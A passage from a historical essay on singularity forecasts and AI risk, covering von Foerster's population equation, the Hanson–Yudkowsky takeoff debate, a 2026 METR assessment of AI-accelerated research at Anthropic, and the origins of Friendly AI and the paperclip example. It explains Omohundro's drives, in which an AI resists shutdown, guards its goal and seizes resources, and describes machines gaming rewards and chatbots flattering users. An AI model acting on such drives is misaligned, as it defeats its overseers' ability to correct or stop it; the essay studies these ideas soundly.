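Here N is the population and t is the year. In this formula, the population becomes infinite on Friday 13 November 2026, although the paper gave a margin of five and a half years either way and the choice of a Friday the 13th was partly a joke. Munafo's formula has the same form but uses rounder numbers and puts the singularity in 2027.

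The paper's underlying idea was serious. Most animals compete for food and space, so crowding slows their growth. People can talk and cooperate, so a larger population might invent better ways to feed itself and grow faster. In the growth equation, a is about 1, so each doubling takes about half the time left before the predicted date. The curve had fitted the past so well that, according to the paper, Napoleon could have predicted the date to within 30 years from the figures available to him.

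The date has now passed with a little over 8 billion people alive. For a long time the forecast seemed accurate. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that the population was still ahead of the formula in 1994, halfway to doomsday. UA.News' *Von Foerster's 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026) reports that the population began to fall behind around 1993. The two accounts barely conflict, because the formula gives about 5.6 billion for 1994, almost exactly the actual population.

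But the growth rate had departed from the formula thirty years earlier, when it peaked in the early 1960s instead of continuing to rise. By 1994 the formula put population growth at 3 per cent a year, and the actual rate was about half that. The total population stayed on the curve for so long only because growth after the Second World War had at first been faster than the formula predicted.

The forecast assumed that more people would produce better technology, that better technology would keep more children alive, and that those children would have large families. Technology improved and more children survived, as expected, but people who could afford to feed many children chose to have few. The birth rate is now less than half its 1960 level. Correio do Estado's *Cientistas fazem previsão assustadora sobre o fim do mundo* (2026) reports that the United Nations expects the population to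 peak near 10.3 billion in the 2080s. Von Foerster and his colleagues had called for smaller families, but thought it would be extraordinarily difficult to set up any mechanism to control the birth rate, which fell in most countries without one.

This failure is an imperfect guide to machines. People may choose to have small families, but a company with better AI can spend its profits on more computers. Still, machines improving machines also depend on outside things, including paying customers and factories that deliver. Alexander Chislenko, one of the Extropian regulars, suggested in 1998 that people always fix on whichever quantity is about to peak, and that they had gone from population to energy to space travel to computing. He recalled working out with his young son how soon the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years.

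### The 1998 exchange on Vinge

Chislenko was contributing to the fullest early discussion of these questions. Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea, including Good, Drexler and the physicist Freeman Dyson, and thirteen did. Vinge replied to them, and the discussion then continued on the Extropians' list for two weeks in September.

Bostrom complained that Vinge had combined three claims: that technological progress becomes extremely fast (verticality), that superintelligence arrives, and that people cannot know what the world will be like afterwards (unpredictability). Any of them could be true without the others. Without nanotechnology, for example, even a superintelligence could not turn the Earth into a giant computer in a few days, though much else might change quickly. Bostrom expected nanotechnology without superintelligence to bring very fast progress but no singularity,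 because people would still have to design every complicated machine.

He found unpredictability the least convincing of the three, and thought the idea created a mental block. If nothing people did now had foreseeable effects on the world after the singularity, they would have no reason to try to make that world good. He thought some things were already predictable, such as that a superintelligence would spread into space at a large fraction of the speed of light, and that its makers' values would shape what it did there.

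The physicist Michael Nielsen added that a prediction need not be certain to be useful. Nobody knew for sure that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole in 1996, but Clinton was more likely to win. Some limits would also apply to any machine. Relativity gives strong reasons to think that no signal can travel faster than light, and mathematicians have proved that no ordinary computer can solve certain problems efficiently. Nielsen pointed out that physicists are still discovering such limits in theories they have had for decades. In 1982, they used only facts known since the 1920s to show that quantum mechanics forbids a device that copies unknown quantum states.

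Hal Finney answered Vinge's goldfish analogy with one about insects, in a post reprinted in a selection by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998). A butterfly understands nothing about people, but it avoids large moving animals and so behaves as if it had predicted that a person might catch it. People might likewise predict the few things about superhuman minds that matter most to their own survival without following those minds' thoughts, and even this limited knowledge would refute the claim that nobody can know anything about them.

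Vinge partly conceded this point. He restated his claim to say that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable", and said that over the past five or ten years he had found a more level-headed view, close to Hanson's, increasingly plausible. In this view, a superhuman mind might have conscious thoughts much like a person's, but draw on an extraordinarily good intuition that unconsciously sorted through vast amounts of information.

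They made less progress on how fast the change would come. Hanson asked readers to imagine an engineer whose job is to make itself 1 per cent smarter, over and over. If the job stays equally hard, each round takes less time than the last and the engineer's intelligence explodes. But engineers usually make the easy improvements first. Students learn the most valuable ideas early, and further years of school add less. Average scores on intelligence tests had risen throughout the century without rising any faster. Computers had made chip designers far more productive, yet Moore's law had not accelerated, because the chips had become harder to design.

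Hanson's last example, chip design, is his best because it had the feedback that Good described. Better chips made better design tools, yet the pace of progress stayed steady. Schooling and intelligence tests never had that feedback, since a higher test score does not help anyone redesign a brain. The weakness of the chip example is that human designers remained in charge throughout, and their own minds did not speed up.

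More doubted two steps in Vinge's argument. He accepted that people would build human-level AI, but saw no reason for it to turn quickly into superintelligence, since cognitive scientists already had human-level minds and had not made people any smarter. He also thought speeding up a mind would help less than Vinge expected, because the fast thinker would still have to run experiments and wait for the results.

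More was even less convinced that a superintelligence would transform the world in days, and expected "a Surge, not a Singularity." He argued that it would need money and the cooperation of people and companies, and have to work mostly at their pace. Computers had taken decades to clearly raise productivity because businesses first had to reorganise their work.

More's point about cognitive scientists is weaker than his point about institutions. People could copy software ten thousand times, or edit it and test the result the same afternoon, which nobody can do with a good scientist's brain. Vinge also had a reply to the second objection. Writing about how technology spreads, he predicted that new technologies would be so much better and so easy to install that people would adopt them even after investing heavily in the old ones.

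The September discussion tried to identify the reason for expecting such speed. Vinge had compared the change to the step from natural selection to human thought. In *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims* (1998), Hanson took this to mean that progress speeds up as the processors doing the thinking get faster, and he raised two problems. First, progress had accelerated greatly over the past hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed. Second, computers had become vastly faster in the twentieth century without much increase in economic growth.

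Finney replied that computers might have to reach some threshold before they made much difference. He suggested that once their total power was millions of times that of all human brains, problem-solving might increase to match. Hanson answered that even if computing power kept growing at its usual rate and came to dominate the economy, output would double perhaps every two years, which might not be fast enough for Vinge's scenario. That would still be one of the sharpest changes in history, since the world economy now takes about twenty years to double.

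Vinge ranked his scenarios but did not defend the ranking. He put a very hard takeoff among large numbers of small connected computers first, and a future with no singularity, because people never learned to manage complex software, second. Hanson gave up, writing "O.K. Uncle" and complaining that Vinge had dramatic opinions about how soon and how fast things would change but was unwilling to argue for them. The complaint was fair, because the comparison with evolution makes a speed-up plausible but gives no way to tell whether it would last a week or a century.

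### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson then made a forecast that was almost as startling in *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), which models economic history as periods of steady exponential growth with sudden jumps between them. He estimated that the human economy doubled about every 224,000 years while people lived by hunting and gathering, every 909 years once they farmed, and every 6.3 years under industry. In his model, the world has not yet reached the industrial rate because the change from farming is still under way.

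The move to farming made growth about 250 times as fast, and the move to industry then multiplied that rate by about 140. Bostrom takes up the idea near the start of *Superintelligence* (2014), where he writes that another jump of the same size would make the economy double about every two weeks. Hanson thought machine intelligence was a likely cause of such a jump. At that rate the economy would double 26 times in a year and become 67 million times larger, so physical limits would presumably end this growth within months.

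Two jumps are very little evidence for a third. Nobody measured the Stone Age economy, and estimates for the distant past are too rough to show whether growth came in steps, as Hanson thought, or followed a smooth hyperbola like von Foerster's. But the model shows that a person can reject the prediction of infinite growth and still expect an enormous acceleration. Hanson disagreed with Vinge and Yudkowsky mainly about who would experience it. He thought the whole economy would speed up together, as firms bought, sold and copied one another's improvements.

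### One project or many

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this in 2008 on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog they both wrote for. Yudkowsky thought a single project might build an AI that improved its own design, pull far ahead of everyone else within weeks or even hours, and end up more powerful than the rest of the world combined.

*Why AI may not foom*, a later essay on the models used in the debate, notes that Yudkowsky often compared self-improving AI to a nuclear chain reaction. A splitting uranium atom releases neutrons, which can split other atoms. If each split causes on average slightly less than one more, the reaction dies away. If it causes slightly more than one, the reaction grows until something stops it. In 1942 the physicists who built the first reactor, in Chicago, took it past this point by a few parts in ten thousand, and its power began to double every two minutes. Yudkowsky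 thought AI might behave similarly, with each improvement leading to few others for years until a slightly better design set off a cascade.

The reactor grew exponentially, so a runaway in this sense can happen without *a* being above zero, but only if an AI can make most of the improvements without outside help. Hanson thought no project would be so self-sufficient. Companies get most of their tools and ideas from other companies, and even secret inventions leak as staff change jobs and rivals study the product. Britain led the industrial revolution and grew rich from it, but other countries soon copied its machines. Hanson expected AI projects to share improvements in the same way, so the leader would usually be only a little ahead.

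The growth equation shows when a small lead would matter. Suppose two projects share nothing, one starts 10 per cent ahead of the other, and the slower one's first doubling takes two years. If a is zero, the leader stays 10 per cent ahead for ever, which is a lead of about three months. If a is −1, the gap shrinks to 1 per cent after 20 years. If a is 1, the leader goes to infinity after 3.6 years, when its rival has improved only elevenfold. Sharing would shrink the gap in every case. So one project could take everything only if a were above zero and the project kept its secrets for long enough.

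These disagreements stemmed from a difference over what intelligence consists of. Yudkowsky believed a few deep insights account for most of it. He often pointed out that human brains are larger than chimpanzee brains but built on nearly the same plan, yet only humans reached the Moon. If he was right, one team could find the missing insights, and its machine could apply them to its own design. Hanson believed most of intelligence is a huge stock of particular knowledge and skills, which no single team could build up alone. They already disagreed about this in 1998, when Hanson contrasted Yudkowsky's "few big wins" with his own view that progress in AI takes "lots of little insights" and years of experience.

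Sandberg had put the same problem in economic terms in the 1998 exchange. He asked how small a group could be and still develop technology indefinitely without outside help, and guessed that the answer was between the population of a small nation and the whole world economy. If he was right, no laboratory could run away from everyone else, though a machine that could do the work of millions of specialists would change his answer.

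In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky identified the central unknown as the "returns on cognitive reinvestment", which is roughly what *a* measures. He separated this from the question of whether an explosion would be local or spread across many projects. That improved on the 2008 debate, because runaway growth could occur with many firms sharing the gains, or one secretive firm could lead while progress stayed slow.

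### AI speeds up AI research

For decades nobody could test any of this because machines did so little AI research. In autumn 2026 the evaluation group METR spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* concluded that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

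The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that progress on Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that the company had not simply begun to increase its training compute faster. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with a lot of uncertainty, and thought the true speed-up could be from 1.3 to 3 times.

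This is good evidence that the feedback Good described in 1965 now exists. It also surprised some people who follow AI closely. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), recalls that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Mowshowitz thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement (RSI) less than a year away.

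The evidence for a runaway is weaker. A rate that doubles once could be the start of hyperbolic growth or a single jump to a new steady pace, like the jumps between Hanson's growth modes. Telling them apart would require seeing the rate double again, in less time. Nobody knows how a point on the index relates to I in the equation, either. METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR also saw no serious bottleneck in the next twelve months, but it had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the work and had little confidence in that conclusion.

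Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures. In informal polls, those who used its best internal model estimated on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Infobae reports that METR considered this very weak evidence, partly because making individuals faster does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, had examined a similar gap in July, after Anthropic reported an eightfold rise in the amount of code it produced. If coding became instantaneous, a researcher who had spent half the day on it and half on work that code cannot replace, such as deciding what to try, would get at most twice as much done. In one case that METR (2026) worked through, coding had become at least 23 times as fast but researchers were only 2.75 times as productive, because they had moved most of their time to other work. Progress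 would speed up by even less, since experiments also need computers. Kwa presented the model as his own opinion, and some of his colleagues disagreed with it.

The same arithmetic applies to research as a whole. If machines took over a quarter of the work and did it instantly, the work left for people would limit the speed-up to 1.3 times. If they took over half, the limit would be two times, and at 90 per cent it would be ten times. Most of the speed-up therefore comes near the end, when machines take over the last tasks people were doing.

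Those last tasks may be much harder, because people tend to start by automating the work that machines do best. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that METR had concluded AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own (statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

These results partly support both sides of the 2008 debate. Yudkowsky was right that AI would feed back into its own development, and that the effect could show up within a year or two. But the gains at Anthropic have come mainly from models assisting human researchers, not from a machine that found a deep insight and rewrote itself. That is closer to Hanson's picture of many small improvements, though it is less reassuring than he might have hoped, because machines that are poor at big ideas can still speed up a field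 that advances mostly through small ones.

The evidence on how easily improvements spread is also mixed. Anthropic removed most of the findings that METR considered most informative. McCandlish explained in the same statement that publishing the causes of the speed-up might give others "a roadmap" for going faster. The company can apparently keep some secrets, at least for a while, and it had not released the models behind the acceleration. But its worry makes sense only if rivals could use the information, which fits Hanson's argument that improvements spread easily.

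In 1998, Vinge had suggested another sign. He expected the most effective research groups to stop running short of scientists and engineers as the singularity approached. Anthropic's researchers told METR that they still used AI mostly as an assistant, though there were signs that models would soon contribute more on their own.

### Slow institutions

More's argument about institutions closely resembles a modern one by the researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, but they expect people and organisations to set the pace at which it changes the world, because adapting to a technology takes longer than inventing it. They also see a widening gap between what AI can do on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

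Kapoor and his colleagues concede more than More, who doubted that human-level AI would lead quickly to superintelligence and made his point about institutions as a fallback. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, although they do not assume that this ends in superintelligence. Their argument would hold even if the machines improved very fast. A hospital that receives a brilliant new drug design still has to wait for the trial, and a company that buys an AI accountant still has to decide who is responsible for the accounts.

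How reassuring this is depends on the kind of change. An AI company is also an institution, but an unusually quick one. Its staff build the models, use them the same week, and can test many improvements on their own computers without asking a regulator or persuading a customer. Slow hospitals and courts could therefore delay AI's effects on medicine and law for decades but barely delay the next model.

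## Why did some who wanted superintelligence soon come to fear it?

In January 2000, Eliezer Yudkowsky hoped that a self-improving AI would pass human intelligence by 2005, or by 2010 at the latest. About three years later he concluded that the machine he had first imagined would have killed everyone. He still expected such machines to become enormously powerful, but he no longer believed that a sufficiently intelligent mind would also be good. Nick Bostrom had rejected that belief by 1998 and came to fear superintelligence for a simpler reason, that its builders might make a mistake.

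Much of the story of Yudkowsky's change of mind comes from essays he wrote in 2008 as lessons in how clever people fool themselves. In one, *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he admits that he is not sure what order the events happened in, "let alone what year", and that he can't stand reading his old work. Some of that work survives, so readers can check his account against it.

### The argument from 1997

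In *My Childhood Death Spiral*, Yudkowsky recalls that when he came across the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1996, he knew at once that he would spend his life creating one. Someone asked how he knew that a superintelligence would be moral, claiming that intelligence has nothing to do with being a good person. He thought the claim was plainly false, because he had worked out his own ethics by thinking, and nobody can explain the Prisoner's Dilemma, a standard puzzle about when to cooperate, to a chimpanzee. He concluded that superintelligence would bring "supermorality".

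By 1997 he wanted something closer to a proof. He reconstructs it in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, while warning that he doesn't fully trust his memory of it. With the fifth step made explicit, it runs as follows:

1. Either life has a meaning, so that some outcomes really are better than others, or it has none.
2. If it has none, every outcome is worth the same, and no decision can be a mistake.
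3. People can therefore ignore that possibility and act as if life has a meaning, even though they don't know what it is.
4. Philosophers have failed to find the meaning in 2,500 years, so the problem is probably too hard for human beings. A superintelligence could solve it.
5. Once it had found out what was right, it would do it.
6. So building a superintelligence is the right thing to do, if anything is.

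The first three steps can be written as a calculation. Let p be the chance that life has a meaning, and let B and N be the values of building the machine and of not building it if life does have a meaning. If it has none, both choices are worth 0. Building is therefore worth p × B, and not building is worth p × N, so building is the better choice whenever B is larger than N, however small p is. By the same argument, anyone who warned that a superintelligence would wipe out humanity was saying either that this would be right, and so should happen, or that nothing was right, and so there was no reason to object.

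The main flaw is in the fifth step. Yudkowsky assumed, without noticing, that what people mean by "right" is whatever an argument could compel every mind to do. There may be no argument that moves every possible mind. A machine could understand human moral reasoning perfectly and have no wish to act on it, much as a scholar can master the rules of a religion without wanting to obey them. If some argument did compel every mind, people might still find its conclusion appalling.

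The zeros in the calculation are also wrong, because people would still rather live than die even if the universe contained no meaning of the kind Yudkowsky was looking for. If the machine would leave them worse off by L in that case, the advantage of building it becomes p × (B − N) − (1 − p) × L, so the decision now depends on p. When the possible gain and the possible loss are the same size, building is worthwhile only if p is above one half.

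One document from the time suggests that he remembered the argument fairly. In *The Singularitarian Principles*, which he published in January 2000 and revised in April 2001, Yudkowsky considered a future in which superintelligences had no reason to be fond of people and broke them up for "spare atoms". He wrote that perhaps the machines would be right, and people would agree if they were clever enough to understand. He thought that even if everyone knew any superintelligence would exterminate humanity, people might still unite behind this "Shiva-Singularity". Being killed while bringing a superior mind into existence seemed to him less pointless than dying of old age or in a war.

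### Racing nanotechnology

In the same document, he explained why he was in such a hurry. He argued that someone would eventually create either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and that people could choose only which came first. He believed that nanotechnology would inevitably lead to a very short global war, whereas a superintelligence could at least have a conscience. He also argued that delay would require coercion, which would drive the work towards rogue states and terrorists. Meanwhile, 150,000 people were dying every day, and he wanted his four grandparents, who were all still alive, to survive.

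In *The Plan to Singularity* (2000), Yudkowsky set out how to win the race. Volunteers would write a basic AI system and give it away, as programmers had done with Linux. Companies would use it to find errors in software, a job he thought people did badly because their brains had not evolved for it. The profits would support an AI industry, whose improvements would feed into a "seed AI" that could understand and redesign itself. The last step was to run the finished program on rented supercomputers. He called source code "the natural domain of AI", a good guess given how much programming AI systems now do.

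Yudkowsky expected opposition and did not intend to let it stop him. His ideal path included rich supporters in Silicon Valley, no interference from politicians, and opponents of technology who were worried about something else. If American laws became too inconvenient, the project could move to Australia or, if necessary, China.

This strategy depended on the 1997 argument. Getting the superintelligence before the superweapon makes sense only if the superintelligence is not itself a superweapon. His figure for deaths also supports less hurry than he thought. At 150,000 a day, a year's delay would mean about 55 million more deaths, a little under 1 per cent of the people then alive. Even someone who counted only those people, and was certain that the machine would end death, should have accepted a year's delay to reduce the risk of extinction by one percentage point. So his case for speed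 required him to believe that a delay would make the machine hardly any safer.

### An institute to build it

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins on 27 July 2000, according to *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The institute soon made much of his plan obsolete. He now thought that a small private team might be able to write the seed AI without the support of a whole industry.

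The institute's statements show that its founders set it up to build a superintelligence, not to warn people about one. Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status* (2001) includes an announcement from Yudkowsky that the long-term purpose was "to directly implement the Singularity" by designing and teaching the first AI to surpass human beings. The timeline also quotes the purpose given on the institute's tax return, "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", and dates that wording to 2000 to 2006.

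The word "Friendly" doesn't prove that safety was part of the plan in July 2000, because American charities file these returns after the year they cover, and by then Yudkowsky had begun to change his mind.

### A problem with the donor

In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, Eliezer Yudkowsky traces his change of mind to a thought that seemed minor at the time. He believed he had shown that nobody had a good reason to fight over the singularity, because a superintelligence would do what was right for everyone. Then it occurred to him that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life turned out to be meaningless.

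Yudkowsky's premises led to an easy answer: if nothing is right, then it isn't particularly right to respect what people prefer. But people would then have a reason to support a rival project that promised to respect their preferences, and he thought he had ruled out that sort of conflict. He was also thinking of Brian Atkins, who was paying for the institute and would presumably rather not die, whatever the meaning of life was. Yudkowsky felt that someone who helps out of altruism should not come to regret it.

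Yudkowsky therefore set out to give the AI a fallback morality, a set of goals to follow if it found that no objective morality existed. He expected this to be a small fix. But it made him ask for the first time how a programmer would write a morality into a machine, without relying on the machine to discover one. He later thought that his reasons for taking up the question hardly mattered, because he learned how hard it was by working on the details.

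In this account, Atkins was already funding the institute, so the episode would have happened after July 2000. The April 2001 revision of *The Singularitarian Principles* shows Yudkowsky partway through the change. He wrote that he had once been sure that "superintelligent meant super-ethical", adding in brackets that this was "probably true". But the invention of Friendly AI, he said, had made things "a bit more complicated". If there was no objective good, he would choose endless growth for every human being as the goal.

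### Friendly AI

Yudkowsky (2001) developed the repair at almost book length in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*. He used "Friendly AI" to mean producing machines that make real-world plans and that benefit people without harming them, even once they have improved far beyond human intelligence. Designers therefore could not rely on the AI being too stupid to get round a rule, or on its believing something false, because both safeguards would fail as it became more intelligent. He also thought it prudent to assume, as Vinge had argued against Drexler, that nobody could confine it by force.

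He wanted to give the machine goals rather than a list of commands. He imagined a planet where two political parties, the Dexters and the Sinisters, fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both want fewer accidents and disagree only about which side is safer. An AI ordered to keep everyone on the right would be obeying one party's guess, whereas an AI that wanted to prevent accidents could look at the evidence and choose the safer side, even if its programmers had guessed wrong. Ideally, it would also correct mistakes in the programmers' moral philosophy.

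The example is weak because the two parties share a goal. Many moral disputes continue after both sides agree on the facts, and then a machine needs some way to choose between goals. Yudkowsky hoped it could learn the standards people use when they judge moral ideas, such as consistency and lack of bias, but he had no finished method for teaching them.

Yudkowsky already knew the kind of story that later made these fears famous. A sceptic might describe an AI that is asked to solve the Riemann hypothesis and turns the whole Solar System into computers to do it, killing everyone. Yudkowsky answered that the story is disturbing only because everyone who hears it can tell that this would be unfriendly. He argued that if designers could build an AI that fully understood how people make that judgement, it would recognise the problem too.

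In 2001 he treated catastrophe as a design fault that a good engineer could avoid. He had seen that knowledge alone might not give a machine goals and that people might have to supply them, but he still called this a matter of design. He had not yet concluded that a machine with the wrong goals would certainly be lethal. A few years later he disowned his design, and in a 2006 message to several mailing lists he described *Creating Friendly AI* as "a legitimate example of what not to do".

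### Steering the future

Yudkowsky says he finally gave up his old view while trying to write a science-fiction story. The plot involved a mindless physical effect that forced events towards a particular result. He had been comparing human intelligence with natural selection, which also produces intricate results but without foresight. The story gave him a third example, and he decided that each of the three was an "optimization process", which pushes the future into a narrow range of possibilities.

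This helped Yudkowsky because the word "goal" had misled him. When people hear that a machine has a goal, they imagine someone who wants something and might, on reflection, decide to want something better, which they would never expect of a physical effect. Yudkowsky began to picture an AI as a mechanism with separate parts. One part predicts what each available action would lead to, another scores the predicted outcomes, and the machine takes the action with the best score. Changing the scores would make the machine use the same predictive skill to pursue different outcomes, and improving its predictions would not correct a bad score.

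He then re-examined the design he had favoured in 1997 and concluded that it would have turned everything within reach into general-purpose tools, such as "computers without programs to run". This follows from the old argument, because a machine that has not yet discovered its purpose has a reason to collect whatever would be useful for any purpose, including the material in people's bodies and cities.

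Yudkowsky dates this change to after a paper he was writing in 2002. One commenter on his essay remembered most of it happening about a year earlier, and being intensely relieved when *Creating Friendly AI* appeared in late 2000 or early 2001. The first version listed in the timeline is from April 2001, so the commenter's memory of its publication is slightly off. Their dates for the change could both be right if the commenter meant the decision to work on safety and Yudkowsky meant the moment he became certain of the danger.

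In a 2012 exchange, Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the institute, said that Yudkowsky had "made a complete U-Turn". Yudkowsky did reverse his position on reaching the singularity as quickly as possible, but the documents show that he changed his mind gradually. He kept the plan to build a superintelligence, which remained the institute's stated purpose until 2006.

### Park benches and paperclips

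Bostrom had rejected the crucial premise while Yudkowsky still believed it. In his 1998 comment on Vinge, Bostrom called it a mistake to think that a sufficiently intelligent being would rebel and choose some worthier purpose. At most, he argued, this was true of human psychology, which a superintelligence need not share. He saw nothing implausible in a superintelligence whose only aim was to turn the matter of the universe into "the greatest possible number of park benches".

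This did not especially alarm Bostrom, because he found it hard to imagine why anybody would build such a thing. He thought a superintelligence would have its creators' values unless they made a serious mistake, which was one reason he considered the distant future partly predictable. Yudkowsky took part in the discussion that followed on the Extropians' list, so he probably had access to the answer to his 1997 argument at least two years before he began to doubt the argument.

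By 2002 Bostrom had become much more interested in the serious mistake. His paper *Existential Risks* defined its subject as dangers that could wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential. He listed ways humanity might end suddenly, roughly in order of probability, though he said the ranking was mainly meant to provoke discussion. "Badly programmed superintelligence" came fourth, after the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the possibility that we live in a computer simulation and somebody switches it off. In his example, which was close to Yudkowsky's, people ask a machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns the Solar System into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked.

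Here Bostrom explained how sensible people could build a dangerous machine. They might ask it to solve a problem because the answer would be useful to them, but the machine would treat solving it as its ultimate goal, whether or not that served any human end.

In his 2003 paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Nick Bostrom replaced the park benches in the example with paperclips. He described a superintelligence that turned first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories, and resisted every attempt to change its goal. The same resistance could help people if the first goal was a good one. A friend who cares about you will not choose to become someone who wants to hurt you, and a friendly machine would have the same reason to stay friendly.

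Bostrom still recommended building a superintelligence soon, as long as people took great care, partly because it could protect them from other dangers such as nanotechnology. In his 2002 paper, he had also proposed developing protective technologies before dangerous ones.

### Two theses

Two general claims grew out of this work, and Bostrom gave them their current names in 2012. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that most final goals give a machine reasons to pursue the same few intermediate goals, including staying in operation and acquiring resources.

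The second owes most to Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), he asked what harm could come from a robot that only wanted to play chess. His reasoning applies to each decision the robot makes:

1. It chooses actions according to how much they should help it to win at chess.
2. It can't win games while it is switched off, so it has a reason to prevent people from switching it off.
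3. If somebody gave it a different goal, it would stop trying to win, so it has a reason to protect the goal it has.
4. More computers, energy and money would help it to play better, so it has a reason to get them, including from people who want to keep them.

The last three steps don't depend on chess. The robot would have much the same reasons if its goal were to cure a disease or make paperclips. Omohundro called these tendencies "drives", meaning that they would appear unless the designers counteracted them.

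Even a modest goal can be unsafe. Suppose a machine has to make exactly 100 paperclips, and after making them it is 99.9 per cent sure that it has counted correctly. If it is designed only to maximize the chance of success, it could still use the world's resources to build better counting equipment. To avoid this, designers would have to make it take side effects into account or stop when the result is good enough.

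The two theses explain how a machine could kill people without hating them, but not how likely this is. Developers don't pick goals at random, so if they usually succeed in giving machines goals that include human welfare, it matters little that most other goals would be fatal. The danger is also greater if one machine can gain power faster than people can correct it, a possibility Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in late 2008.

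The commenter Roko made a deeper objection under *My Naturalistic Awakening*. He said that his own mind did not work by scoring possible futures and choosing the best, and gave the example of a simple program that switches forever between two outputs, A and B, and never tries to reach a preferred state. Another commenter suggested that the program might prefer a history in which A and B alternate. Roko answered that by this definition everything pursues a goal, because an observer can always invent a preference that fits what a thing does.

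Roko was right that the definition then predicts nothing. A rock would "prefer" to lie still, but that gives no reason to expect it to seize resources. Omohundro's argument applies to machines that compare possible outcomes and plan to bring about the ones they score highly. Yudkowsky accepted in reply that humans do not fit this model neatly. In 2008 it was an open question whether developers would build machines that fit it, and Roko thought they would be unwise to try.

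### Training machines on happiness

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, was one of the institute's most persistent critics. He agreed that superintelligent machines could be dangerous, but he thought the technical problem was manageable. In *Super-intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2001), he argued that laws like Asimov's would fail because a clever machine would look for loopholes, like a lawyer. He wanted to give machines emotions instead. Developers would first train fairly simple machines to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then build this ability permanently into more intelligent machines, which would learn to act in ways that made people happy.

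Hibbard had foreseen that a machine that maximised average happiness might let unhappy people die, so he wanted it to value each person separately, as a mother values each of her children. He also insisted that it should have no interests of its own.

In May 2003, Yudkowsky objected on the SL4 list that "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" with happy faces would satisfy such a machine. He argued that the machine would appear to work well as long as it was too weak to replace people. Hibbard replied that this confused intelligence with a reflex. A baby first loves its mother for simple things such as warmth and milk, he argued, but comes to value her as a person as its mind develops. He added that he loved to hear happiness in his wife's voice and had never been tempted to replace her with a doll and a tape recording.

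Yudkowsky and Hibbard resumed the argument in 2006, after Yudkowsky drafted a book chapter suggesting that Hibbard's machine might fill the galaxy with molecular pictures of smiley faces. Hibbard answered that a superintelligence would surely be able to tell such pictures from human smiles, since people do so easily. Yudkowsky replied that Hibbard was imagining a machine that reviews its instructions and notices that they are silly, whereas "the AI *is* the code". He argued that by the time the machine could make the tiny faces, their smiles would far outweigh people's frowns.

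In *Magical Categories* (2008), Yudkowsky explained why examples alone cannot settle what a machine learns. Three pixels, each black or white, can form eight different pictures. A concept sorts each picture into "smile" or "not a smile", so there are 2⁸, or 256, possible concepts. If a teacher labels five of the pictures, eight concepts still fit every label but disagree about the other three pictures. With realistic photographs, vastly more concepts fit the labels, and the machine's way of learning determines which one it adopts.

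He illustrated this with a story about an army project. Researchers trained a program to spot camouflaged tanks. It classified 100 new photographs perfectly, but in the Pentagon's own tests it did no better than chance. The photographs with tanks had been taken on cloudy days, and the program had learned to recognise the weather. Yudkowsky could not find the source of the story and said it might not be true. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) complained that the story concerned one kind of neural network, which Yudkowsky had confused with reinforcement learning, a general framework in which a machine learns from rewards.

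Hibbard's 2001 plan used "relatively simple machines" to learn what happiness looks like, and then fixed the result in place. A later superintelligence could tell a smiley face from a person, as Hibbard rightly said, but its rewards would still depend on what the simpler machines had learned. It might know exactly what its makers had meant and still be rewarded for something else. Hibbard's 2004 version kept updating the definition of happiness, using agreement from whoever the machine currently recognised as human. Who counted as human still depended on the machine's own learning.

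In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012), Hibbard conceded a different mistake, because the machine would get more reward by altering people to make them easier to satisfy. He maintained that the smiley-face claim was wrong, but called it "moot". Yudkowsky had made a similar point in 2008, when he wrote that even a machine with a perfect concept of a human smile might wire people's faces into permanent smiles. Hibbard had therefore accepted the general problem, that a machine may find a way to earn its reward that its makers would hate, though he still rejected Yudkowsky's smiley-face example. Developers now train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and the chatbots have learned to flatter users as well as help them.

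### Whose machine?

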